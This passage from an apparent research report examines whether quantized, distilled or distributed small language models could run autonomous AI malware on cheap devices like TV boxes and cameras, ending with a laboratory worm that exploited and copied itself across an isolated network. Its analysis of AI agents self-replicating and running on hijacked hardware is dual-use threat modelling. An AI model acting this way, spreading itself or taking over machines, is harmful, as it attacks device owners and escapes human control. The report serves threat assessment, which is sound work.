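At this precision, accuracy depends heavily on how a model was trained. Ma and colleagues also tested a 7B and an 8B model that other developers had converted to 1.58 bits after ordinary training. These averaged 50.8 and 49.8 on 11 tests, while the much smaller BitNet averaged 60.7. An attacker therefore can't convert just any open-weight model to 1.58 bits and expect it to work, and has to rely on the few released models that were trained for this precision.

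In September 2026, Georganas and colleagues measured 29 ternary models from seven families. Fourteen of these came from two research series with no model above 4B. The newest ones are larger and more interesting:

- PrismML made a ternary version of Qwen3.6-27B. It takes up 7.2 GB and averaged 80.5 over 15 tests, compared with 85.1 for the 16-bit original and 72.7 for the larger 2.8-bit version.
- PrismML's 1-bit version of the same model takes up 3.9 GB and averaged 76.1.
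- DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026) is a mixture-of-experts model that fits 20B parameters into 5.3 GB and uses about 1B of them per token.

The developers reported all of these scores, which are impressive but weaker on the skills an agent needs. The original 27B model scored 80.0 on tool calling and the ternary version 74.0. The 1-bit version scored 66.0, according to gmagazine, a website that reprinted PrismML's results. PrismML says the ternary model is not yet strong at long coding tasks, in which it has to run, test and repair its own work. DeepGrove gave its model very little training for agent tasks.

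Such models change what fits on a cheap device. An 8B model at 4 bits is too big for a 4 GB TV box, but PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 8B gguf* takes up 2.18 GB, which would leave just under 2 GB for the cache and the box's own software. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 4B gguf* takes up 1.07 GB. The 1-bit 27B model would still not fit on the box, because running it needs roughly another 1.3 GB for working data, but it could run on a board with 8 GB. The ternary 27B model needs 8.4 GB even with a short text, which is slightly too much for that board.

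### A larger model or more bits?

A device with a fixed amount of memory can hold a large model at low precision or a smaller one at higher precision. At 4 bits and above, which choice is more accurate depends on the task. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer et al., 2025) compared Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B at 4, 8 and 16 bits, counting the memory for both the parameters and the cache. For science questions that depend heavily on knowledge, 4 bits was generally the best use of memory. For competition mathematics, more bits were better. An 8B model at 8 bits (8.9 GB) consistently beat a 14B model at 4 bits (9.3 GB).

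Liu and colleagues reached a different result for programming. Their 32B models at 3 bits took up about as much memory as a 7B model at 16 bits and scored around 17 points higher. However, a 7B model loses almost no accuracy at 4 bits, so running it at 16 wastes memory and makes it a weak baseline. A 14B model at 8 bits would have been a stronger one.

On a device with 4 GB of memory, a smaller model at higher precision might be the better choice for an agent that has to keep a lot of tool output in its context. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics test, a 4B model at 4 bits that could write 10,000 tokens beat a 1.7B model at 8 bits that could write 18,000. But each needs about 3.9 GB in total, more than a 4 GB device has available. With 3 GB free, the 4B model has room for a cache of only about 3,700 tokens, while the 1.7B model has room for about 10,000.

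Training for low precision favours larger models even more. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) estimates that, for models trained with quantization and limited to 8 GB, the best precision is 2 bits with evenly spaced values, or 1 bit with values placed to fit the parameters best. These estimates come from formulas relating performance to size and precision, so they are less reliable than a direct test. PrismML's results suggest the same, since its 1.71-bit model beat the 2.8-bit version of the same model. But its table does not include an ordinary model of about 10B parameters at 4 or 5 bits, which would need similar memory and is what a buyer or an attacker would otherwise use.

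### Distillation

The other main way to make a small model is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The student can learn from the teacher's answers or from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information. Liu and colleagues' four models learned from 800,000 examples produced by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Google's Gemma 3 1B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, both common choices on single-board computers, were also made using distillation. Developers can use distillation and quantization on the same model, since distillation changes the number of parameters and quantization changes the number of bits used to store each one.

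Developers sometimes prune a large model, which means cutting parts out of it, and then use distillation to repair the damage, which can be severe. When Das and colleagues removed 1% of one type of component from a 0.8B model, its score on a reading test fell by 16 points, whereas quantizing the model to about 5 bits left the score at 94 out of 100.

Prejzner's 7B model was made from the 11B model in this way, so comparing the two shows what can be lost. At 3 bits, the 7B model passed 31 tasks and the 11B model passed 48. Six other tasks included an instruction to use the first city in a list that was not sorted by distance. Even at 8 bits, the 7B model got none of these right, while the 11B model got all six. In this comparison, having fewer parameters reduced accuracy more than quantizing to 3 bits did.

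### What test scores miss about long tasks

A quantized agent can make many more mistakes while completing almost as many tasks. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested agents that handled customer requests using tools. Quantizing Google's Gemma-4-31B from 16 to 4 bits hardly changed its success rate on telecoms tasks, which went from 66.7% to 65.4%. But the share of tool calls that named a tool the agent didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

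The score stayed flat because the test allowed ten failed calls per task, which was usually enough for the agent to recover. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results with a limit of two failed calls, the 4-bit version fell almost 17 points behind. Malware may also have fewer chances to recover, since a failed action on someone else's machine can leave traces or crash something.

Nearly all the mistakes the 4-bit models made were ones the 16-bit models also made, but less often. Models that rarely made them at 16 bits mostly stayed reliable at 4 bits, and Qwen-3.6-27B succeeded about 96% of the time at both precisions. Only two of the ten combinations of model and task showed a clear rise in errors. A simple prompt to diagnose and correct each failed call removed most of Gemma's problem. So 4-bit quantization is not bad for agents in general, but a final score is not enough to tell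 whether it is bad for a particular agent.

Quantization may also make it harder for a model to settle on an answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of failures, the quantized model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The words most affected by quantization included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which models use to start a new line of thought. Liu and colleagues found that quantizing to 4 bits did not lengthen their models' output, but quantizing to 3 bits did, especially for the 1.5B model.

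Studies differ on whether quantized agents recover less well when a tool fails. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models on twenty tasks with five prompts. Depending on the prompt, the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 7B did from 50 points worse to 35 points better than the 4-bit version. Jang and colleagues tested a larger model, Gemma, over many more runs and found that it recovered equally often at both precisions.

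Gemma's extra errors also weren't concentrated late in conversations, as they would be if quantization mainly damaged the model's ability to understand long texts. But those conversations typically lasted only about 16 turns, far fewer than the Toronto worm's calls per target. Suppose quantization lowered the chance of getting a step right from 99.9% to 99.8%, and the agent couldn't recover from errors. Its success rate on a 16-step task would fall by less than 2 percentage points, about the difference Jang and colleagues saw between two runs of the same model. On a 300-step task, it would fall from 74% to 55%.

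## How small models perform as agents

Compression removes only part of a model's ability, so a low-power agent depends even more on how capable the small model was before compression. The newest small models do well on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). A good 4B model usually gets a single tool call right, and the best 27B model handles command-line work nearly as well as a leading commercial model from early 2026. Small models of every size do much worse on long tasks.

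### Scores by size

Four benchmarks cover much of what a general agent does:

- BFCL-V4 tests tool calling. The model has to pick the right function for a request and fill in the details, and some tasks also involve web search or memory.
- In τ²-Bench, the model works as a customer service agent. It talks to a simulated customer, uses tools to look up and change records, and has to follow the company's rules.
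- In Terminal-Bench, the model has to complete realistic technical tasks by typing commands.
- In SWE-bench Pro, the model has to make a change to a real software project, such as fixing a bug, which usually takes many steps.

None of them involves breaking into anything, so they are only indirect evidence about malware.

Alibaba's Qwen team published the table's tool-calling and customer service scores alongside its 4B model, except those for the two smallest models, which it published separately. Most of the command-line and software scores come from *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), by the AI lab of the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin. The last two rows come from Qwen's description of its 27B model, released in August 2026. The sizes are total parameter counts, since a device has to store every parameter, and they can be well above the number in a model's name.

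| Model | Total size | BFCL-V4 | τ²-Bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | about 1B | 25.3 | 11.6 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-2B | about 2B | 43.6 | 48.8 | – | – |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 4B | – | – | 44.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5B | 50.3 | 79.9 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 8B | – | – | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10B | 66.1 | 79.1 | 29.2 | 33.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | 12B | – | – | 21.1 | 21.9 |
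| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | – | – | 73.0 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not public | – | – | 78.2 | 53.4 |

The 27B model's lead over Claude on SWE-bench Pro proves little because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models but used the published score for Claude. The last two rows also use a newer version of Terminal-Bench than the rest of the table.

Tool calling improves steadily with model size, but scores on command-line and software tasks depend at least as much on who made the model. Nanbeige's model beats one three times its size by more than 20 points on both. Nanbeige reported these figures itself, so an independent test might find a smaller lead. The model would also be slow on a cheap device because every token passes through its layers twice, which roughly halves its speed where memory bandwidth is the limit.

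A high score on one benchmark may not carry over to a similar one. Qwen's 4B model scored 80 on τ²-Bench, but *LFM2.5-2.6B*, Liquid AI's announcement of another small model, reports a score of 5.45 for the Qwen model on a newer test of customer service at a bank. All five models in that comparison, from 2.6B to 9.7B, scored between 3 and 6. Qwen's 4B and 9B models also scored only about 18 on DeepPlanning, which tests planning of things like trips and shopping under many constraints.

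Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer a frontier model, and the gap to the current ones can be large. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (November 2026) tested agents on a new and difficult kind of programming, working directly on the parameters of other language models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, the best open-weight model in the test, scored 7.5. Malware would hardly need this skill. But developers had no chance to prepare their models for this benchmark, which may be one reason the gap is much wider than on familiar ones.

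### Why long tasks are hard

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) on tasks at six levels of difficulty. The models had eight simple tools for searching a made-up database. The easiest tasks needed no tools, while the hardest needed 8 to 12 tool calls and required the model to follow a set of constraints throughout. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

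| Model | No tools | One tool | Two tools in sequence | Next step depends on a result | Combining sources | Long plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80 | 44 | 39 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 44 | 68 | 80 | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 92 | 76 | 72 | 20 | 36 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75 | 84 | 84 | 56 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100 | 96 | 72 | 59 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 98 | 82 | 51 | 42 | 10 |

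Each level has only five tasks, so one odd task can change a score a lot. All of GPT-5's failures without tools were on one task, where it used technical terms that the automatic scorer didn't recognise. Size is also a poor guide to performance, as the 14B version of Ministral did worse than the 8B version at every level. But the drop from left to right is too large and consistent to be an accident of the scoring.

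Part of the drop is simple probability. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is:

chance of success = pⁿ

The table shows how quickly this falls as tasks get longer.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

One of the Toronto worm's targets could plausibly require 300 calls. To have an even chance of getting them all right, a model would need to be right 99.77% of the time.

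An agent that can recover from mistakes doesn't need a perfect run. Suppose it notices a share d of its failed steps and gets one more try at each, with the same chance of success as before. The success rate per step becomes:

p′ = p + (1 − p) × d × p

If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and notices 80% of its errors, retrying once after each error it notices raises its success rate per step to 98.8%. Its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%. Noticing errors can therefore matter more than avoiding them. But retries take a lot of time on a slow device. Qwen warns that setting its 27B model to reason less can make a long task slower overall, because hasty analysis leads to more failures and retries.

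The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but models tend to fail repeatedly at the same things. A model that got every step right on half of its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half would still average 95% per step, but it would complete 56% of 20-step tasks instead of the 36% the formula predicts. Retrying would help less, however, because the second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first.

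Ministral 3 8B failed all five attempts at one of the long tasks, each time because of the same error. It made the right tool calls but then wrote out its answer instead of submitting it. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added a reminder to submit, it passed all five. The reminder did not help four other models, which went wrong earlier in the task.

On the long plans, Gemma 4 26B ran out of steps in 41% of attempts and called tools that didn't exist in 36%, while GPT-5 never invented a tool and mostly gave up too soon. Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that telling four models to plan first, then act and then submit made all four worse, by 5 to 33 points. Ministral, which lost the most, wrote careful plans but never carried them out.

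Training can remove some of these habits without making a model bigger. The Nanbeige lab found that many agent failures came from endless repetition or badly formatted output rather than poor reasoning. A round of training against such behaviour raised its 3B model's score on everyday assistant tasks from 56 to 75. The lab also left failed steps in its training examples so that the model could learn to recover from them, but did not train it to imitate those steps.

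### Do agents need large models?

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia argue that agents mostly don't need large models. They point out that agents spend most of their time repeating a few narrow tasks with little variation. They consider small models (most models below 10 billion parameters) good enough for these tasks and much cheaper to run. An agent could use a small model by default and call a large one only for the difficult parts.

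*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou et al., 2026) tested seven local models and two commercial ones on a working home-automation system, using 280 cases. It split the system's work into five jobs: recognising the type of user request, classifying commands, controlling devices, planning automations and writing code for them.

For models of about 26B parameters, the results support Belcak and colleagues. Gemma 4 26B got 90.7% of the cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 95.4%. The difference was statistically significant only in writing code, where Gemma got 80% and Claude got 100%. Kasnesis and colleagues also ran the live system on 46 requests, and a person judged the results. The system handled 40 successfully when Claude did all the work, 39 when Claude did only the planning and coding, and 36 with local models alone. Using Claude only for planning and coding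 cost 28% as much as using it for everything.

Smaller models did much worse. The 0.8B model got 33% of the cases right, the 2B model 53% and Qwen's 4B model 58%. A common failure was acting on things that weren't there, like the unlisted garage light in Saxton's home test. That test was one informal trial with a 1B model that wasn't connected to anything, but Kasnesis and colleagues found the same weakness under controlled conditions. Saxton's model did follow three simple rules, including a two-sentence limit and a ban on brand names, and correctly turned "about a third" into 33%.

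When asked to operate devices that existed only in a different building, Gemma 4 E2B, which has about 5B parameters in total, tried to carry out 87% of the requests, and Qwen's 2B model tried to carry out 67%. Qwen's 4B model instead did nothing in response to 73% of valid requests. The 0.8B model gave the same empty answer to all 116 device requests, so it counted as refusing every impossible one without distinguishing them from valid ones.

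Saxton suggests having ordinary software check each call against the list of real devices. That would have caught the garage light error but missed most of the errors Kasnesis and colleagues saw. Of 70 calls the models made in response to impossible requests, 53 named a real device, but the wrong one.

The tests also ran on a machine with 128 GB of memory, and the device-control prompts averaged about 28,000 tokens. Unless most of the prompt was already cached, a Raspberry Pi 5 processing 156 tokens a second would need three minutes to get through a prompt of that length, and Saxton's board would need nearly 13 minutes.

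The argument for small models applies only partly to malware. Belcak and colleagues have in mind a system that can pass its hardest problems to a large model. An agent that runs its model on another machine could do that if that machine were powerful enough. An agent confined to one TV box would have to handle those problems itself, and planning and coding are the tasks on which the all-local system did worse.

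### How fast small models catch up

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming GPU matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Qwen's 27B model fits this estimate, having come within about five points of Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench six months after that model's release.

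A gaming GPU costs up to $2,500 and is far more powerful than anything in a camera or TV box. Epoch AI's newer figures are even less relevant to low-power devices, because they include open-weight models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The October 2025 estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, was around three months.

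For low-power devices, it is more useful to know how quickly abilities reach smaller models. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) used results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. At that pace, a 3B model would match today's 27B models in about a year. Puri, of the research organisation RAND, cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't always make a model useful. The data are also fairly old, with no Llama model newer than version 3.3. But Nanbeige's results point the same way. Its model beat Qwen3.5-9B on every agent test only four months later, with less than half as many parameters.

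The smallest models seem to be improving more slowly. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), an independent evaluation, compared the Qwen3.5 models with the previous generation on an index that combines several tests. The 9B model scored 32, a gain of 15 points over its closest predecessor. The 4B model gained 9 points to reach 27, the 2B gained 3 to reach 16, and the 0.8B gained 2.5 to reach 9. So a forecast based on 9B or 27B models may overestimate how capable models that fit in 1 GB of memory will soon be.

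### What each size can be relied on to do

At about 1B parameters, a model can follow a few plain rules and sometimes make a simple tool call, but it needs other software to check everything it does. It can also sound far more competent than it is. Gemma 3 1B, the model in Saxton's test, scored 24% on Lamouille and colleagues' multiple-choice exam, where guessing gets 25%. But it ranked first of the 25 models tested when another AI model graded how well they taught.

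Models with 2B to 4B parameters can usually handle one tool call at a time. Karmakar and Chatterjee looked for the smallest model that was almost certain to pass at least 80% of the tasks at each level. A 3B model was enough for single tool calls, but no model of any size qualified for two calls in sequence, though a 2B model met a 70% standard. Liquid AI recommends its 2.6B model for tool use and data extraction, and advises against using it for coding agents or tasks that need a lot of knowledge. This is also the largest size that fits comfortably on a 4 GB device when quantized to 4 bits. Nanbeige's model suggests that the best 3B models can now do more, but they still fail more than half of the command-line tasks.

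A model with 8 or 9 billion parameters can handle short sequences of tool calls and complete perhaps a third of realistic command-line tasks. It needs a board with 8 GB of memory, since Qwen's 9B model takes up about 6 GB when quantized to 4 bits. It also often gives a wrong answer when it should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis found that when Qwen's 9B model didn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 82% of the time instead of declining, compared with 80% for the 4B model.

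Small models also tend to write more than larger ones, which offsets some of their speed advantage. Qwen's 2B model produced about 390 million tokens in Artificial Analysis' tests, while the 27B model from the same family produced 98 million.

Models with around 30 billion parameters are the smallest that can often complete a multi-step technical task alone. They are still unreliable on the hardest tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed only 20% of the difficult agent tasks in Agents' Last Exam on its first attempt. An ordinary 4-bit model of this size needs about 16 GB of memory, so most low-power devices could run it only by sharing the work with other devices.

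## Running one model across several devices

Distributed inference, the method Anthropic used on fifteen linked TV boxes, lets a group of machines run a model too big for any one of them. For example, a 26B model that takes up 16 GB would fit on six machines with 3 GB free each. But the machines have to exchange messages to generate each token, which often takes longer than the calculation itself. Researchers have developed the method mainly for people who pool their own computers, at home or as volunteers on the internet.

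### Two ways to split a model

In pipeline splitting, each machine holds several consecutive layers of the model. The first machine computes its layers and sends the result, a list of numbers, to the second, and so on until the last machine produces a token. That token goes back to the first machine, which starts on the next one. Only one machine works at a time, so pipeline splitting makes room for a larger model but does not speed up the calculation.

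Tensor splitting divides every layer among the machines, which all calculate at once. This can be faster because each machine reads fewer parameters per token. However, the machines must combine their results about twice per layer, and each time they wait for the slowest. *Prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8B model needs 64 of these exchanges per token. A pipeline of four machines needs about four messages per token.

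### The delay for each token

Wang, Rosing and Tian (2026), in *LEDGE*, give formulas for both methods. Leaving out some small fixed costs, they are:

pipeline: time per token = sum of the machines' computing times + sum of the hop delays

tensor: time per token = sum over all exchanges of (slowest machine's computing time + exchange delay)

A hop is one transfer between machines. Its delay is the time a signal takes to cross the link (the latency) plus the amount of data divided by the bandwidth.

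Suppose ten machines form a pipeline and each hop takes 20 ms. Every token needs ten hops, including the return to the first machine, so network delay alone adds 200 ms per token and limits one conversation to 5 tokens a second. If each machine also computes for 30 ms, a token takes 500 ms and the speed falls to 2 tokens a second. With tensor splitting, 64 exchanges of 20 ms each would take 1.28 seconds per token, so the speed would be below one token a second even before counting computing time.

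The pipeline formula matched one test of Petals, an early system of this kind, but underestimated the delay in another, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum. *Petals* (2022) introduced the system as a way for volunteers to run large models together over the internet. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) used it to run a 70B model on three servers with GPUs, where each token took 437 ms on a fast network. Adding a delay of 50 ms in each direction raised the time per token to 637 ms. The formula predicts this 200 ms increase because each token makes four trips: one from the user to the first server, two between servers, and one back to the user. In a test of a 176B model on twelve simulated servers, the same change added about 950 ms per token, while the formula predicts 650 ms.

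Bandwidth matters much less than latency when a model generates text for one conversation, because each token requires devices to send very little data. The 30B model that Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* needed about 13 KB per token for each hop. The 70B model ran at the same speed when Borzunov and colleagues cut the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits a second.

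Reading a long prompt can be slow over a network, because the machines have to pass on data for every token in it. At 13 KB per token, 2,000 tokens of tool output come to 26 MB, which would take more than 10 seconds to cross a single 20-megabit-per-second link. A slow link would therefore affect an agent more than a chatbot.

### One conversation and many

A group of machines can produce far more text in total than it can for any one conversation. In a pipeline with only one conversation, most of the machines are idle at any moment. They can use that time to work on other conversations, so the slowest step sets the limit on total output:

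total tokens per second ≤ 1 ÷ time of the slowest step

In the example with ten machines, each machine can finish its part of the computation for a token every 30 ms. The group could therefore produce up to 33 tokens a second across about 17 conversations, if the network could carry the data. Each conversation would still run at only 2 tokens a second.

The slowest step can be sending data between devices rather than doing calculations. In *Communication-Aware Model Distributed Inference via Latent Representation Compression*, Gholami, Davarakis and colleagues (2026) compress this data to shorten the transfers. In one simulation of a 2B model running on four machines, compression cut the average time of the slowest transfer from 222 ms to 124 ms and lowered the model's quality score by less than 1%. The group also ran the model, split into seven stages, on real Raspberry Pi boards over Wi-Fi.

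Machines can also process a batch of conversations together, as data centres do. Chen and colleagues' system, BloomBee, ran a 30B model on three gaming GPUs with links of only 20 megabits a second. It produced a total of 67 tokens a second across 32 conversations, or about 2 tokens a second each. The speed per conversation is the relevant one for an agent working through one task, because the agent uses only one conversation.

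### Internet links and local networks

Chen and colleagues compared a data centre's network with the internet by running the same 30B model over each. Passing on the data for 32 conversations took 10 ms in the data centre and 58 ms between machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication rose from 18% to 57% of the total time, even though the internet connections were good.

A very large model can run faster on several servers connected over the internet than on a single GPU too small to hold it. Borzunov and colleagues ran the 176B model on 14 servers across Europe and North America and got 0.83 tokens a second. They calculated that a single GPU would reach at most 0.18 tokens a second, because it would have to keep fetching parameters from the computer's main memory.

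Home networks have lower latency than long internet links. Li and colleagues connected a desktop computer, two laptops and a phone over Wi-Fi with a latency of 3 to 7 ms. Together the four devices had 37 GB of free memory, slightly too little for a 70B model at 4 bits. The researchers' software therefore keeps some layers on disk, and each device loads its next layers while the others are computing. Generating each token took 0.67 seconds, compared with 10 seconds on the desktop alone.

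The desktop and one of the laptops had gaming GPUs, so these were not low-power devices. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier system, TPI-LLM, which ran a 70B model on devices with only 4 GB of memory each, at 30 seconds per token. At that speed, the 50,000-token task from the earlier example would take 17 days, compared with about 9 hours on the home devices with GPUs.

### Clusters of small boards

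In *HALO* (2026), Zheng, Xu and colleagues used tensor splitting to run TinyLlama, a 1.1B-parameter model, across eight Raspberry Pi 4 boards connected by cable. It generated about 1.1 tokens a second. Lamouille and colleagues got 3.9 tokens a second from a different 1B model on a single Pi 4. The two groups used different software, which may explain part of the gap, but the comparison suggests that splitting a model this small slows it down.

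Li and colleagues found the same with larger models. Their software selects which devices to use, and for the 8B and 14B models it selected only the desktop. When they spread the 8B model over several devices according to each device's memory, each token took five times as long.

When a model is too big for one board, adding boards speeds it up only to a point. Wang and colleagues built a simulator and checked it against ten real Jetson and Raspberry Pi boards, where its average error was below 4%. They used it to simulate a 14B model at 16 bits, run with tensor splitting on large groups of Raspberry Pi 5 boards. Going from 32 boards to 64 made the model only 1.6% faster, even with every board connected directly to a central router. When groups of eight boards shared a cable to the router, the model ran fastest on eight boards and took twice as long on 64.

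The best way to split a model depends on the network. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of an 8B model, tensor splitting was best on fast wired networks and pipeline splitting on slow links. On a link of 10 megabits a second, the best pipeline was 26 times as fast as a tensor arrangement that was best on a fast office network.

The table compares the main results. The speeds are for one conversation unless stated otherwise.

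| Study | Machines | Connection | Method | Model size | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues | 3 servers with data-centre GPUs | simulated, 100 ms round trip | pipeline | 70B | 1.6 |
| Borzunov and colleagues | 14 servers with GPUs | internet | pipeline | 176B | 0.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 servers with gaming GPUs | limited to 20 megabits a second | pipeline | 30B | 67 over 32 conversations |
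| Li and colleagues | 4 home devices, 2 with gaming GPUs | Wi-Fi | pipeline | 70B | 1.5 |
| Li and colleagues | the same 4 devices | Wi-Fi | tensor | 8B | 0.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 8 Raspberry Pi 4 boards | cable | tensor | 1.1B | 1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 32 Raspberry Pi 5 boards, simulated | cable | tensor | 14B | about 3 |

### When machines leave or messages go missing

If one machine in a pipeline switches off, the model loses that machine's layers and its part of the cache of earlier tokens. The model cannot continue until another machine with the same layers takes over and rebuilds the missing cache.

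Petals can keep running a model when a server disappears because several servers hold each layer and the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server. The user's computer sends a replacement the data it had sent to the lost server, and the replacement recalculates only the missing part. Servers also check from time to time whether they should switch to other layers to fill a gap.

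Borzunov and colleagues tested the method with a 7B model split into four stages and compared it with starting again after every failure. The speeds are in tokens per second for a text of 1,024 tokens.

| Chance that a transfer fails | Starting again | Petals method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.01% | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.48 | 7.8 |
| 1% | did not finish in an hour | 2.2 |

Even rare transfer failures are a serious problem when generating long texts. Generating 1,024 tokens in four stages takes about 4,100 transfers, so if one transfer in a thousand fails, the chance of finishing without a failure is less than 2%. This test simulated failures on four GPUs in one computer, so the speeds are higher than they would be over the internet.

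A poor connection can slow a group of machines down even if none of them leaves. On Zheng and colleagues' eight boards, losing 5% of the data packets made each token take 4.4 times as long, because the boards had to wait for the network to resend the lost packets. Their system, HALO, stops waiting after 10 ms and continues without the missing data. This works only if the missing data are unimportant. In one test, an 8B model normally solved 72% of a set of maths problems. Losing some of the strongest signals inside the model cut this to 24%, while losing the weakest ones reduced it only to 70%. HALO therefore predicts which parts of the calculation matter least and gives those to the boards with the worst connections.

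### A small model on the device and a larger one elsewhere

A weak device can send every query to a stronger machine, as the Toronto worm's agents did. Researchers have also tried splitting the work between a small model on the device and a larger one on a server.

One method is speculative decoding. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, accepting them up to the first mistake. Checking five tokens takes the large model about as long as writing one, because in both cases it reads its parameters once. If the small model drafts k tokens and each has a chance a of being accepted, the average number of tokens gained per round is:

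tokens per round = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

This includes one token that the large model adds itself.

*Speculation at a Distance* (Lyu, Irukulapati and Champati, 2026) shows that network delay often cancels out the gain. In one example, the device drafts five tokens at 10 ms each, the large model accepts 70% of them, and checking takes 50 ms. A round produces 2.9 tokens on average, which the large model could have written alone in 147 ms. Drafting and checking take 100 ms, so the method is faster only if the network's round trip takes less than 47 ms. Running both models on the server would be faster still.

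A low-power device would do much worse than the one in this example. A Raspberry Pi 5 running a 1B model takes about 106 ms per token, so it needs more than half a second to draft five tokens, and the server could have written ten in that time. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is for the server's operator, because a server that leaves the drafting to its users' devices can serve more users at once. In the example with 10 ms per drafted token, it could serve twice as many.

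*SpecRelay* (2026), by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Apple, describes a system meant to avoid waiting for the network. The device keeps drafting and sending tokens before earlier replies arrive, and it answers some queries without the server. With 250 ms of added network delay, the system produced 1.95 times as many tokens a second as an earlier system on one set of questions and 1.55 times as many on another, sending 47% and 39% of the queries to the server, respectively. It was as accurate as the large model. But the earlier system also drafted on the device, so these figures don't show whether SpecRelay would be faster than a server running both models. The devices in these tests also had GPUs.

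Models can also divide the work by task. *Minions* (2025) had a small model on the device read long financial, medical and scientific documents and exchange messages with a frontier model in the cloud. This cut cloud costs by a factor of 30, but the pair reached only 87% of the performance of the cloud model alone, partly because the small model struggled with instructions with several steps. When the cloud model instead broke the work into simple questions about short passages, the pair reached 98% of its performance at about a sixth of the cost. This fits the evidence that small models can handle single steps but not long plans.

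The stronger machine can also help without running a model. *Accelerating Local LLMs on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices via Distributed Prompt Caching* (2026) describes two Raspberry Pi Zero 2W boards, each with 512 MB of memory, that share a store of processed prompts on a Raspberry Pi 5. When a prompt or part of one comes up again, a board can fetch the saved result instead of processing the text from the beginning. The two boards still work if the Pi 5 is switched off, but much more slowly.

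## Laboratory malware that uses a victim's computer to run its model

Most of the AI malware that researchers have built gets around the limits of weak devices by running its model on a stronger machine. The prototypes show that an agent can take over devices like cameras and work from them, but only Anthropic's experiment with TV boxes shows such a device running the model.

### The Toronto worm

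Guan and colleagues released their worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and gadgets. Each run lasted seven days without human help. In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations.

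On average, the worm therefore controlled 70% of the network and copied itself to 62%. The paper gives the first figure as 73.8%, which is 23.1 divided by 31.3 instead of by 33, the size of the network.

Most individual attempts failed. The table adds up all 15 runs.

| Stage reached | Attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack started | 954 | 100% |
| Right weakness identified | 785 | 82% |
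| Full control gained | 346 | 36% |
| Copy started | 306 | 32% |

The worm made up for failed attempts by trying again, often from a different machine. If every attempt had a 32% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 69% of the time. But the success rate varied widely between machines, from 15 of 15 attempts on the easiest to one of 54 on the hardest. In most failures to gain control, the model correctly identified the weakness but then wrote faulty attack code.

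Four of the 33 machines imitated devices that could not run the model: a network camera, a printer, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. In the 15 runs, the worm gained full control of the camera 10 times, the gateway and the sensor 13 times each, and the printer 14 times. The worm's program then ran on the device and sent its queries to a model running elsewhere.

Cameras and routers therefore extend the worm's reach but not its computing power. The worm can attack other machines from a hijacked camera, and can survive there if the owner cleans the rest. The experiment could not measure how much reach these devices add, because every machine on the network could already connect to every other. It also included no ordinary home router. The devices were virtual machines, so the experiment did not test whether the worm's program would run within a real camera's memory.

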